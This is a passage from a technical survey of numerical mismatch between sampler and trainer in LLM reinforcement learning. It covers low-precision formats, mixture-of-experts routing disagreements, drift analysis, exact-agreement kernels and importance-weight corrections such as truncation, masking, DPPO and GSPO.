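With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.32 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.006 for one with probability 0.99. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, which keeps the average mismatch low. The largest distortions affect tokens where the model could easily have continued differently. Several credit assignment methods, such as the segment method of Guo and colleagues, concentrate on the same tokens.

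### Fewer bits in the sampler, or more in both engines

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes generation faster but rounding coarser. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-bit format in the sampler and kept 16 bits in the trainer. The 8-bit format has three bits for the digits after the first, whereas BF16 has seven. The table shows the speed-up in generation.

| Model | What the sampler stores in 8 bits | Speed-up of generation |
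|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | most weights and activations | 10–20% |
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | key-value cache only | 38% |
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | both, and attention | 44% |
| Mixture of experts, 30 billion | most weights and activations | 30–50% |

The cache matters so much for the smaller model because its answers ran to 20,000 tokens. With a 16-bit cache, the engine frequently ran out of memory and had to interrupt answers, wasting work it had already done.

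Each of these changes increased the mismatch, which Qiu and colleagues measure as the KL divergence between sampler and trainer. Storing everything in 8 bits increased it most. For the dense model, the divergence stayed stable during training as long as the trainer corrected for it with importance weights. For the mixture-of-experts model, it grew, and in one long run it passed 5 at around step 700, as accuracy fell sharply.

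Using 8 bits in the trainer too made the engines more alike and kept the divergence in a reasonable range, but it did not noticeably speed up training. Gradients vary more in size than weights do, and when they were stored in the same 8-bit format as the weights, many fell outside its range. That run failed after about 500 steps. Storing the gradients in a second 8-bit format with a wider range avoided this.

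Higher numerical precision helps only if both the sampler and the trainer use it. *Defeating the trainer-generator* examines a set-up in which the sampler uses BF16 and the trainer uses 32-bit numbers. The trainer's probabilities are more accurate, but they differ from those the sampler used to generate the samples.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), Qi and colleagues switch both engines from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. BF16 uses eight bits for a number's scale and seven for its digits, while FP16 uses five and ten, so FP16 rounds eight times more finely. In FP16, both orders of the addition above give 2.015625. Qiu and colleagues describe the resulting drop in divergence as substantial, and the switch takes no additional memory. But FP16 can't store anything above 65,504, and very small gradients become zero, so the trainer has to rescale its gradients.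 Some rounding error also remains, so the engines' results still differ slightly.

### When the engines choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a *router* at each expert layer scores the experts for every token and selects the few with the highest scores. If it selects four, and the fourth expert scores 0.301 and the fifth 0.300, a rounding error of 0.001 can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, which changes the input to every later layer.

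The two engines often select different experts for the same token. The model that Yu and colleagues tested selects four experts at each of 24 layers, and the engines selected different sets at 3.69 layers per token on average. They agreed at every layer for only 8% of tokens. The differences in probability grew with the number of layers on which the engines disagreed. Their standard deviation was 0.240 for tokens where the engines agreed at every layer and 0.457 where they disagreed on at least seven.

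Even where the engines used the same experts in every layer, the deviation was three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in expert choice at earlier tokens may be responsible, since they affect the current token through attention. They could not test this properly because the engines had used the same experts throughout the prefix for only 0.25% of tokens. The evidence is also correlational, since they did not force the engines to use the same experts.

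One precaution that adds little overhead is to leave the router out of the 8-bit conversion. When Qiu and colleagues did this, the mismatch early in training fell almost to the level seen with a 16-bit sampler. Raising the router's precision further to 32 bits made little difference.

In *routing replay*, the sampler records which experts it selected, and the trainer uses the same ones rather than recomputing the selection. Ma and colleagues introduced a version called R3 in 2025. The records are small. With four experts selected per token at each of 24 layers, an answer of 8,000 tokens needs 768,000 entries, which take up less than a megabyte at one byte each.

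Jin and colleagues argue that replay has a less visible drawback. Suppose a layer selects two experts per token. The sampler chose experts 3 and 7, but without replay the trainer would now choose 3 and 9. With replay, expert 7 gets a gradient from this token and expert 9 gets none. The router also doesn't learn from this token whether expert 9 was a good choice. Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient can differ from the one the trainer would compute with its own choice of experts.

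Whether this is a fault depends on why the choices differ. If the two experts were nearly tied and rounding swapped them, the recorded choice is as good as the other, and it is the one that produced the text. If the router has changed through training, replay makes the trainer use an outdated choice. Results are mixed on whether replay does worse with staler samples, as one would expect in the second case. On AIME 2025, replay made almost no difference to GRPO with one update per round (65.4% with replay, 65.2% without). With 16 updates, which make the samples staler, replay raised accuracy from 40.0% to 48.7% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 61.1% to 53.1% on ZebraLogic.

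Their alternative, router drift control, lets the trainer choose its own experts and skips the answers on which the engines disagree most. For each layer, it computes how often each engine used each expert over the whole answer, and measures the difference between the two distributions as

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e} |u^{\mu}(e) - u^{\pi}(e)|,$$

where $u^{\mu}(e)$ is the share of the sampler's selections that went to expert $e$ and $u^{\pi}(e)$ the trainer's. It averages $d$ over the layers and drops the 8% of answers with the highest scores, comparing only answers of similar length. The score can miss disagreements that cancel. If the engines swap experts 7 and 9 at one token and swap them back at another, both distributions stay the same and $d$ is zero.

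In asynchronous training, dropping answers and using capped importance weights averaged 65.4% on the two AIME tests. Replay averaged 60.9% without the weights, so we can't tell much about replay itself from comparing the two. Importance weights alone averaged 59.9%, so dropping answers added 5.5 points.

### Truncated sampling and changed tokens

The sampler's probabilities can also differ from the trainer's by design. Chat systems usually draw only from the most likely tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k) or as many as it takes to reach a given total probability (top-p). Suppose the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9. The sampler rescales them to sum to 1, so a token with probability 0.45 under the full model is drawn with probability 0.50. If the trainer computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the ratio of its probability to the sampler's is 0.9 for every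 token drawn at this position. The excluded tokens are a worse problem, because the sampler never draws them and no importance weight can make up for their absence.

One can apply the same truncation rule in both engines, as Zhang, Chai and colleagues do, or switch truncation off during training. Jin and colleagues used truncation only for evaluation, so their training samples include more unlikely tokens than the answers they tested.

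For agents, converting between tokens and text is another source of mismatch. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so if the software converts an agent's message to text and back between turns, the trainer may score tokens that the sampler never produced. Zhang, Chai and colleagues avoid this by passing the original token IDs along.

### Making the two engines agree exactly

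Numerical mismatch disappears if both engines perform the same operations in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) presented *batch-invariant* kernels, which compute the same result for an answer regardless of what else is in the batch. In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* built on this work and demonstrated a training run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the two engines' probabilities were bitwise identical.

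Large models are harder because their layers are spread over several processors, each computing part of a sum. The trainer and sampler usually split the work differently, since the trainer needs memory for gradients and the sampler needs it for its cache. Jiang's system therefore divides every such sum into fixed pieces and adds them in the same tree-shaped order, however many processors share the work. For the Gated DeltaNet layers, an earlier fix used the sampler's token-by-token algorithm everywhere, which made a layer's training pass 4.4 times slower in Jiang's measurements. Jiang instead computes the state at the start of each chunk first and then processes the chunks in parallel, and the pass takes only 1.4 times as long.

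With a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, exact agreement made generation take 31% longer and training 19% longer. The whole step took 25% longer, rising from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds. Reward did not meaningfully improve over 50 steps, although a run that short would miss any harm from mismatch that builds up slowly.

The slowdown from eliminating the mismatch has since shrunk. In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin still called complete elimination impractical because it would slow generation too much. A month later, Shen and colleagues' collaborators at vLLM reported exact agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 8.7% lower generation throughput. If generation takes 62% of a step, this lengthens the step by about 6%. By November, the method also supported DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a generation step within 10% of the fast baseline, as well as Kimi K3.1 and AMD processors.

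The same month, Zhang, Chai and colleagues achieved exact agreement on 64 of Google's TPU chips. They compare three calculations of each token's probability: when the inference engine samples the token, when it scores the finished text in one pass, and when the trainer scores that text. A difference between the first two points to a fault within the inference engine, while a difference between the last two points to a mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. Their trainer reuses the inference engine's forward calculation and adds separate rules for the gradients.

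Exact numerics set the second factor of the importance ratio to 1 but leave the first unchanged. When the trainer has reached version 18 of the weights, a sample from version 10 is still eight versions old, however precisely the two engines agree. Exact agreement does make this staleness easier to measure. The probability that the sampler recorded is the one the trainer would have computed with the old weights, so the system no longer needs snapshots to find that probability. Removing the staleness would require returning to synchronous training with one update per round. By Shen and colleagues' figures, that would give up a 2.4-fold gain in throughput, a far greater loss than matching the engines causes.

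## How small biases build up over repeated sampling

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, yet reinforcement learning can collapse when the sampler and trainer differ only by rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to a small push in each update that does not depend on which tokens earned reward. The push persists because its target is the sampler, which keeps receiving the trainer's new weights and so moves with the trainer. If the target were fixed, the push would soon fade.

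### Drift and signal

Consider a single prefix. The sampler $\mu$ draws the next token $y_t$, the finished answer earns a reward $R$, and the trainer computes $s(y_t) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, the direction that makes this token more likely. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so the expected update has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s(y_t)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu\big(R,\, s(y_t)\big)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \bar s = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v).$$

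The signal term favours tokens that tend to come with above-average reward. The drift term depends on the rewards only through their average, so it contains no information about which token helped. If the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities, $\bar s$ is zero for the same reason that a baseline contributes nothing in expectation, and the drift vanishes. Otherwise, $\bar s$ is the update that supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's outputs would make. Its entry for the logit of token $v$ is $\mu(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$, the difference between the two models' probabilities.

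### A two-token example

Suppose the trainer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the sampler gives them 0.62 and 0.38, and every answer earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and the signal is zero. Drawing the first token raises its logit by 0.40 units and drawing the second lowers it by 0.60, so the average push on the first logit is

$$0.62 \times 0.40 - 0.38 \times 0.60 = 0.02.$$

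With a learning rate of 1 on the logits, the second logit falls by 0.02, and the trainer's probability for the first token rises from 0.600 to 0.610, about halfway to the sampler's.

The system then copies the new weights to the sampler. This doesn't remove the cause of the mismatch, such as coarser rounding, so suppose the sampler's log-odds stay 0.084 above the trainer's, as they were at the start. The sampler now gives the first token a probability of 0.629, and the next update is almost as large as the last. The table compares this with a sampler that never changes.

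| Updates | Trainer | Sampler with copied weights | Trainer, if the sampler stays at 0.620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.705 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.620 |

With a fixed sampler, the gap roughly halves at each update and training settles at 0.620. When the trainer's weights are copied to the sampler, the trainer's probability for the first token rises close to 1, even though both tokens earn the same reward. The updates toward that token shrink as its probability approaches 1, but they never reach zero.

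Drift can also outweigh a real difference in reward. Suppose half of the answers succeed after the first of two candidate tokens and slightly more succeed after the second. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the first update still favours the first token unless the second raises the success rate by more than about 4 percentage points, which few tokens in a long answer do.

Subtracting the group's average reward weakens the drift but doesn't remove it. In the 17 × 24 example, where that average is 0.5, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 after the correct first step and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after the slip. The update therefore moves the trainer toward the sampler after the correct step and away from it after the slip, regardless of which tokens come next or whether they matter. Marek and Ryabinin note that using an exact value function as the baseline would cancel the drift, because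 the expected advantage would then be zero at every prefix.

### Offline and online training

Policy gradient training becomes supervised fine-tuning if right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and the sampler's weights are never updated. The greater sensitivity of reinforcement learning must therefore come from its rewards or from repeatedly copying new weights to the sampler. Marek and Ryabinin varied both with Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a set of puzzles in which given numbers are combined to reach a target. They added a small offset to the sampler's weights to create a mismatch between the sampler and the model being trained.

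| Rewards for right and wrong answers | Offline (sampler never updated) | Online (sampler updated, with the offset) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | stable | least stable |
| 0 and −1 | unstable | in between |
| centred on the group average | unstable | most stable |

The scheme that is safest in offline training is the most dangerous in online training. Negative rewards cause the trouble offline because the samples never change, so training keeps lowering the probability of the same wrong answers, and log-probabilities have no lower limit. Online, the sampler stops drawing a token once it becomes unlikely, so training stops pushing its probability down.

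Online training has trouble with positive rewards instead, as one would expect from drift. The drift term is proportional to the average reward. When the model solves 80% of the puzzles, the average is 0.8 under the first scheme and −0.2 under the second, so the drift is four times as strong under the first. Centred rewards average zero for each puzzle, which leaves only the drift at individual prefixes.

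Marek and Ryabinin then used Qwen3-0.6B to test offsets of different sizes. They drew the offset at random once and kept it for the whole run, so it acted as a constant bias. The table shows roughly when training collapsed under two methods meant to handle mismatch. DPPO is a variant of PPO that limits the difference between the two models' probabilities instead of their ratio.

| Method | Smallest offset | Middle | Largest |
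|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | step 160 | step 80 | step 20 |
| Capped importance weights | no collapse | step 180 | step 40 |

Training collapsed sooner with a larger offset, as expected if each update adds a bias proportional to the mismatch. Subtracting only the drift term, without importance weights, kept training stable even at the largest offset. This is the best evidence that drift caused these collapses, though the models were small and the answers were at most 512 tokens long.

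### The same recipe with and without mismatch

The sampler and trainer can differ numerically even without an artificial offset in the weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests the effect of these ordinary differences by running one recipe twice, once with the standard inference engine vLLM and once with VeXact, the sampler that matches the trainer exactly. Both runs used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the samples were never stale. The table shows average rewards for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

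| Run | Training problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, at the end | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Since the runs differ only in the sampler, numerical mismatch is enough to ruin training, even without stale samples.

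The VeXact paper repeats the comparison on the smaller model with GRPO, which makes several updates per batch and needs each token's old probability for its ratio. Either the trainer recalculates this probability with the old weights (*recomputation*), or the system uses the value the sampler recorded (*bypass*). Reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, began to fall again around step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds, a second set of problems and a Llama model.

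The usual warning signs missed the start of the decline under recomputation. Many training systems monitor the KL divergence between the old and new policies, estimating it from the ratio $r$ of the new probability to the old one as the average of

$$K_1 = -\log r \qquad \text{or} \qquad K_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

Under recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in $r$ come from the trainer in this setting, so the estimates measure how far the trainer has moved, not its distance from the sampler. Values of $K_1$ can also be negative and cancel positive ones in the average. Under bypass, the denominator is the sampler's probability, and both estimates rose noticeably.

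A different measurement showed the problem earlier. It averages each token's contribution to the loss, $-(r-1)A$, separately for positive and negative advantages $A$. An average over all tokens can hide a bias that depends on the sign of the advantage. Both averages stayed near zero when the denominator of $r$ was the sampler's probability, but they moved apart when it was the recomputed probability, and the shift was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

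Bypass uses the correct denominator but still fails. According to the paper, this is because the gradient improves the trainer's version of the model, while the sampler's version writes the answers. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school problems, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact, none did. That result is surprising, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one can easily move another the wrong way. The test needs repeating before it can count as strong evidence.

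### Objective-level hacking

The sampler's offset stays the same size in the two-token example, but in real runs the mismatch often grows, even though the system keeps copying the weights to the sampler. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that the training objective itself encourages this growth. In *objective-level hacking*, a model exploits errors in how much each token counts, rather than errors in the checker as in reward hacking.

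Let $X_t$ be the contribution of token $t$ to the GRPO objective, and let $w_t = \mu(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ be the sampler's probability for the token divided by the trainer's under the same weights. Averaging $X_t$ over the sampler's tokens is approximately the same as averaging $w_t X_t$ over tokens that the trainer would have drawn. The average of $w_t$ itself is 1. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.62/0.60 = 1.033 and 0.38/0.40 = 0.95, and 0.60 × 1.033 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 1. The objective that training really optimises therefore differs from the intended one by

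$$\Delta J \approx \sum_t \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(X_t,\, w_t\big).$$

The sampler overrates some tokens, and the model can increase this extra term by using those tokens more often in well-rewarded answers and less often in poorly rewarded ones. Doing so doesn't solve any more problems, and it increases the importance of tokens on which the engines disagree.

The formula agrees with the split into drift and signal. At a single prefix, the gradient of $\Delta J$ at the old weights is, up to scaling, the drift term plus a second error. The second error arises because training measures the signal on tokens drawn from the sampler instead of the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin's correction removes the drift but not the second error.

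Dong and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four updates per batch. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of the ratio between the training and inference engines' probabilities. Weighting tokens by a capped importance ratio, which corrects the objective but doesn't change the engines, slowed the growth of the mismatch but didn't stop it.

Their most surprising result is that the mismatch grew fastest with the tightest PPO clipping, even though clipping is supposed to stabilise training. They kept the lower limit on the ratio at 0.8 and compared upper limits of 1.20 (the tightest), 1.24 and 1.28. Clipping affected no more than about 0.35% of tokens at the steps they recorded, but those tokens are not a random sample. GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of tokens, had a clipped share of 8.5% to 15.3%, and the mismatch did not grow in the same way. GSPO also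 uses a different ratio, so this comparison is only indirect evidence against token clipping.

To test the cause directly, they started from the stable GSPO set-up and changed the weights of tokens to which the trainer gave a probability below 0.1:

| Change to the token weights | Abnormal growth in mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Unlikely tokens count 1.2, 2 or 3 times as much | yes, faster with larger weights |
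| Unlikely tokens count for nothing | yes |
| Every token gets a random weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | no |

Giving unlikely tokens either more or less weight did harm, while random weights did not. Over 1,000 updates, errors in random directions largely cancel, and their sum is typically about 32 times the size of a single error. An error that always points the same way adds up to 1,000 times its size.

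Drift also helps explain why reweighting does damage. If token $v$ has weight $\varphi(v)$, the average update matches, up to scale, the update from a hypothetical sampler that draws tokens with probabilities proportional to $\varphi(v)\,\pi_\theta(v)$. For example, a token with probability 0.05 and weight 1.2 counts as if it were drawn 5.9% of the time, assuming all other tokens have weight 1. This sampler always differs slightly from the current trainer, so the push toward it also never ends.

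That explains why the push persists, but not why the gap between the engines grows. Dong and colleagues propose that a feedback loop widens the gap. The engines differ most on unlikely tokens, which distorts the weights of those tokens. The distorted objective pushes the model toward behaviour that widens the gap, which distorts the weights further. Microsoft AI (2026) saw something similar while training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. As answers got longer, the model began to mix foreign words into its reasoning, and these answers coincided with spikes in the difference between the engines.

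The loop is much stronger in mixture-of-experts models. Over the same number of updates, Dong and colleagues saw mismatch rise from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the 30-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the contrast Yu and colleagues found between the two kinds of model before any training. Dong and colleagues say their account does not cover every way training can collapse.

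The damage often occurs well before the reward falls. Dong and colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints and changed the training batches, but training still collapsed. Microsoft AI reports that small numerical differences accumulated until some early runs diverged, and that returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help because the instability had already affected the weights. It instead fine-tuned a fresh model on about a million answers saved from the failed run, then resumed reinforcement learning. The saved answers do not change as the model trains, so the fine-tuning step has a fixed target.

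### The size of each update

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the mismatch as an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one update per batch. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed just as the mismatch rose, and the gradients had been growing too. The true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training problems, so they interpret the growth as noise. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch. The slower run did not simply repeat the faster run's behaviour over more steps, which suggests that the mismatch depends on the weights reached during training as well as on how the engines round.

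Their analysis splits the estimated gradient into the true gradient $g$, a bias $b$ and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, an update with learning rate $\eta$ improves the objective on average by at least

$$\eta\Big(1 - \tfrac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2 + \eta(1 - L\eta)\,\langle g, b\rangle - \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \|b\|^2\big).$$

Dividing a small learning rate by ten divides the first two terms by about ten and the last term, the penalty for noise, by a hundred. Training slows down, but the noise penalty becomes smaller relative to the progress.

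A constantly low learning rate would waste time early on, while training is still stable, so Zhang, Li and colleagues wait for a warning sign before lowering it. In their runs, average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 around step 100, well before training collapsed. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most $C\,T^2$ for answers of $T$ tokens. Every token contributes an error, and later tokens contribute more because the sampler and trainer increasingly reach different prefixes. Tripling the length multiplies this bound by nine, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

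Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of the starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, where the jump came near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only delayed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a jump near step 90, 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on two related models with three settings each.

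Microsoft AI also lowered its learning rate for longer answers, from $10^{-6}$ to $9 \times 10^{-7}$, but for a different reason. In its asynchronous system, longer answers take more time to generate, so they are staler when the trainer uses them. Smaller updates keep the old and new weights closer together.

### Where the explanations compete

Marek and Ryabinin blame bias, as do Dong and colleagues, while Zhang, Li and colleagues put more emphasis on noise. The inequality above shows that the main effect of bias is proportional to the learning rate, just like progress. If drift of a fixed size were the whole problem, a lower rate would only postpone the collapse, and the model would have learned about as much by then. A lower rate can do better than that if noise is to blame, or if large updates move the weights to places where the engines disagree more.

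The results with random token weights in the experiment by Dong and colleagues don't settle the question, because weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 increase the mean square of each token's contribution by only 4%. That increase is small compared with the noise already in the gradients.

The VeXact runs are stronger evidence that noise alone is not enough to cause collapse. They used the same learning rate as the vLLM runs and had ordinary sampling noise, yet they stayed stable. But *Beyond Precision* found that switching from BF16 to the finer FP16 format did not prevent a similar collapse, while its learning-rate schedule did. If drift were the only cause, the much smaller mismatch under FP16 should have delayed the collapse considerably. Most plausibly, some mismatch has to be present to start the process, and the size of the updates affects how fast it grows. Running the *Beyond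 Precision* recipe with an exactly matching sampler would test this.

### Why short experiments can miss the problem

Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding natural settings in which the better methods gave different results within a few hours of computing. When the mismatch is mild, drift takes more updates to build up, and until then a flawed method performs as well as a sound one. They therefore exaggerated the mismatch so that short runs could stand in for long ones. The table lists when training without a correction for mismatch began to fail in several experiments.

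| Experiment | Longest answer in tokens | Start of the decline or collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Marek and Ryabinin, 30 billion parameters, 8-bit sampler | 1,024 | none in 800 steps |
| Marek and Ryabinin, same model, key-value cache cut to 4 bits | 1,024 | within 200 steps |
| VeXact paper, 30 billion, ordinary vLLM sampler | 20,480 | after step 280 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 8,192 | around step 300 |

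The first and third runs used versions of the same model. The run with the coarser sampler lasted longer, possibly because its answers were at most a twentieth as long. Under the $T^2$ limit, the shorter answers could make the error in each gradient up to 400 times smaller. The runs also used different optimisers, batch sizes and problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

Differences of this kind may explain why laboratories disagree about how dangerous mismatch is. Marek and Ryabinin point out that Qiu and colleagues trained stably with an 8-bit sampler and token-level importance weights, while some of Microsoft AI's runs diverged with 16-bit sampling. They consider both results consistent with bias accumulating slowly. The effects of a severe mismatch appear immediately. When Microsoft AI sampled only from the most likely tokens but let the trainer assign probability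 to the excluded ones, training diverged within a few steps.

Even a long training run can be misleading. In the VeXact paper's GRPO experiment with recomputation, the reward was recovering for much of the time between steps 650 and 1,610, so anyone who stopped the run during that recovery could have concluded that the most serious decline was over.

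## Correcting updates made from mismatched samples

Exact kernels don't remove staleness, and many systems run without them, so most training runs learn from samples generated by a slightly different model. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each sample by its importance ratio. This makes updates correct on average, but individual updates can be very noisy. Practical methods therefore limit the weights, which brings back some bias.

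### Exact weights for answers and tokens

For an answer that the sampler $\mu$ wrote, the exact weight is the product of its importance ratios:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ W(y)\, R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right], \qquad W(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t.$$

If the trainer gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the sampler did, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Errors in random directions mostly cancel. If each ratio is equally likely to be 1% too high or 1% too low, the weight usually stays between about 0.7 and 1.3.

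Random errors of 10% are too large for this. The mean of the weights is still 1, but their mean square is $(1 + 0.1^2)^{1000}$, again about 21,000, so a few answers dominate the batch. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by this mean square, so it would be less than one for a batch of 512.

Real errors also have a one-sided part. The sampler is more likely to draw tokens whose probability it overestimates, so the trainer's log-probability on the sampled tokens is lower than the sampler's on average. This part has the same sign at every token, so it adds up over a long answer. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The one-sided part was 7–10% of the average size of the difference during normal training and 51% when training began to collapse.

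Most algorithms avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$. This removes the drift at any single prefix, because

$$\sum_v \mu(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\mu(v)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v) = 0.$$

The per-token ratio doesn't correct how often each prefix occurs. Suppose an answer to 17 × 24 can begin with "20 × 24" or "17 × 20". The sampler chooses "20 × 24" 70% of the time and the trainer would choose it 50% of the time, but both assign the same probabilities to all later tokens, so those tokens have a ratio of 1. Because 70% of the samples continue from "20 × 24", the later tokens in those samples count 1.4 times as much as they should, and those after "17 × 20" count 0.6 times as much.

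The sampler also generates the text after a token, so the credit for choosing "20 × 24" reflects how well the sampler finishes from there. The trainer might do better or worse.

### Limits on token weights

Even a single ratio can be very large when the sampler draws a token to which it assigned a low probability. The table shows the weights that several rules give to a token with a positive advantage, using the limits from Marek and Ryabinin's comparison. A token with a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the update.

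| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Exact ratio | Truncated | Masked | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.110 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.080 | 0.240 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.300 | 0.600 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) caps the weight:

$$w_t = \min(\rho_t,\, C),$$

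with $C = 2$ here. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed it for the mismatch between engines and tested it on a dense 32-billion-parameter model. Several training frameworks, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, have since adopted it. The cap adds a bias toward the sampler. In the second row, the token counts as if the trainer would write it 16% of the time instead of 24%, so the update favours it less than it should.

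CISPO, from the company MiniMax, replaces PPO's clip with the same kind of cap. PPO drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. CISPO keeps the token at the capped weight, so every token still contributes, but a capped token can keep moving the model further from the sampler.

*Masked importance sampling* leaves a weight alone within a range and drops the token outside it:

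$$w_t = \begin{cases} \rho_t & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho_t \le 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Masking protects the update from extreme ratios on both sides, but it introduces a harsher bias than a cap does. The trainer would write the token in the last row 20% of the time, but masking treats it as one that the trainer never writes. IcePop, from the Ling Team, applies such a mask to the *engine ratio*, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, which compares the two engines under the same weights. It applies PPO's clip separately to the *update ratio*, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. A system can then tolerate a large numerical error while allowing only a small change in the policy, or the reverse.

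DPPO decides what to drop by the difference in probability, $|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$, with a limit of 0.2. Like PPO, it drops a token only if the change goes in the direction that its advantage favours. Since

$$|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \mu(y_t)| = \mu(y_t)\,|\rho_t - 1| \le |\rho_t - 1|,$$

DPPO drops only tokens that PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would also drop. It keeps rare tokens such as the one in the third row, whose probability rose by less than one percentage point. This avoids the bias against rare tokens but leaves their large weights in the update. In the experiments with a constant artificial offset, training with DPPO collapsed well before training with truncated weights, so keeping rare tokens did not make DPPO more robust to that offset.

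### Limits on whole answers

GSPO replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

Dividing by length keeps $s(y)$ close to 1, so the limits are tight. Marek and Ryabinin used 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO drops an answer with a positive advantage if $s(y)$ is above the upper limit, and an answer with a negative advantage if $s(y)$ is below the lower limit. Averaging over the answer reduces the noise, but the result is no longer the exact importance weight. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, values of $s(y)$ between the two limits correspond to exact weights from 0.05 to 55, yet GSPO gives all these answers nearly the same weight.

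The tight limits can also cause problems when the error is one-sided. Suppose the trainer's log-probabilities are lower than the sampler's by an average of 0.001 per token. If the system computes ratios from the sampler's recorded probabilities, a typical answer starts at $s(y) = 0.999$, below the lower limit. That limit applies only to answers with negative advantages, so GSPO would drop most wrong answers and keep the right ones before the trainer made its first update. The remaining answers would have positive advantages, the kind that made online training least stable. Computing the ratios from the trainer's old probabilities avoids this, but it also hides the difference between the engines.

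*Sequence rejection* gives an answer full weight or none. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests versions that keep an answer only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} K(q_t) \le \tau,$$

where $q_t$ is a ratio for token $t$ and $K$ is one of the two divergence estimates from the previous section, $K_1 = -\log q$ or $K_3 = (q-1) - \log q$. *Trust region masking*, from Li and colleagues, follows the same principle. The trust region is the set of answers on which the two models are close enough for the update to be reliable, and an answer outside it contributes nothing.

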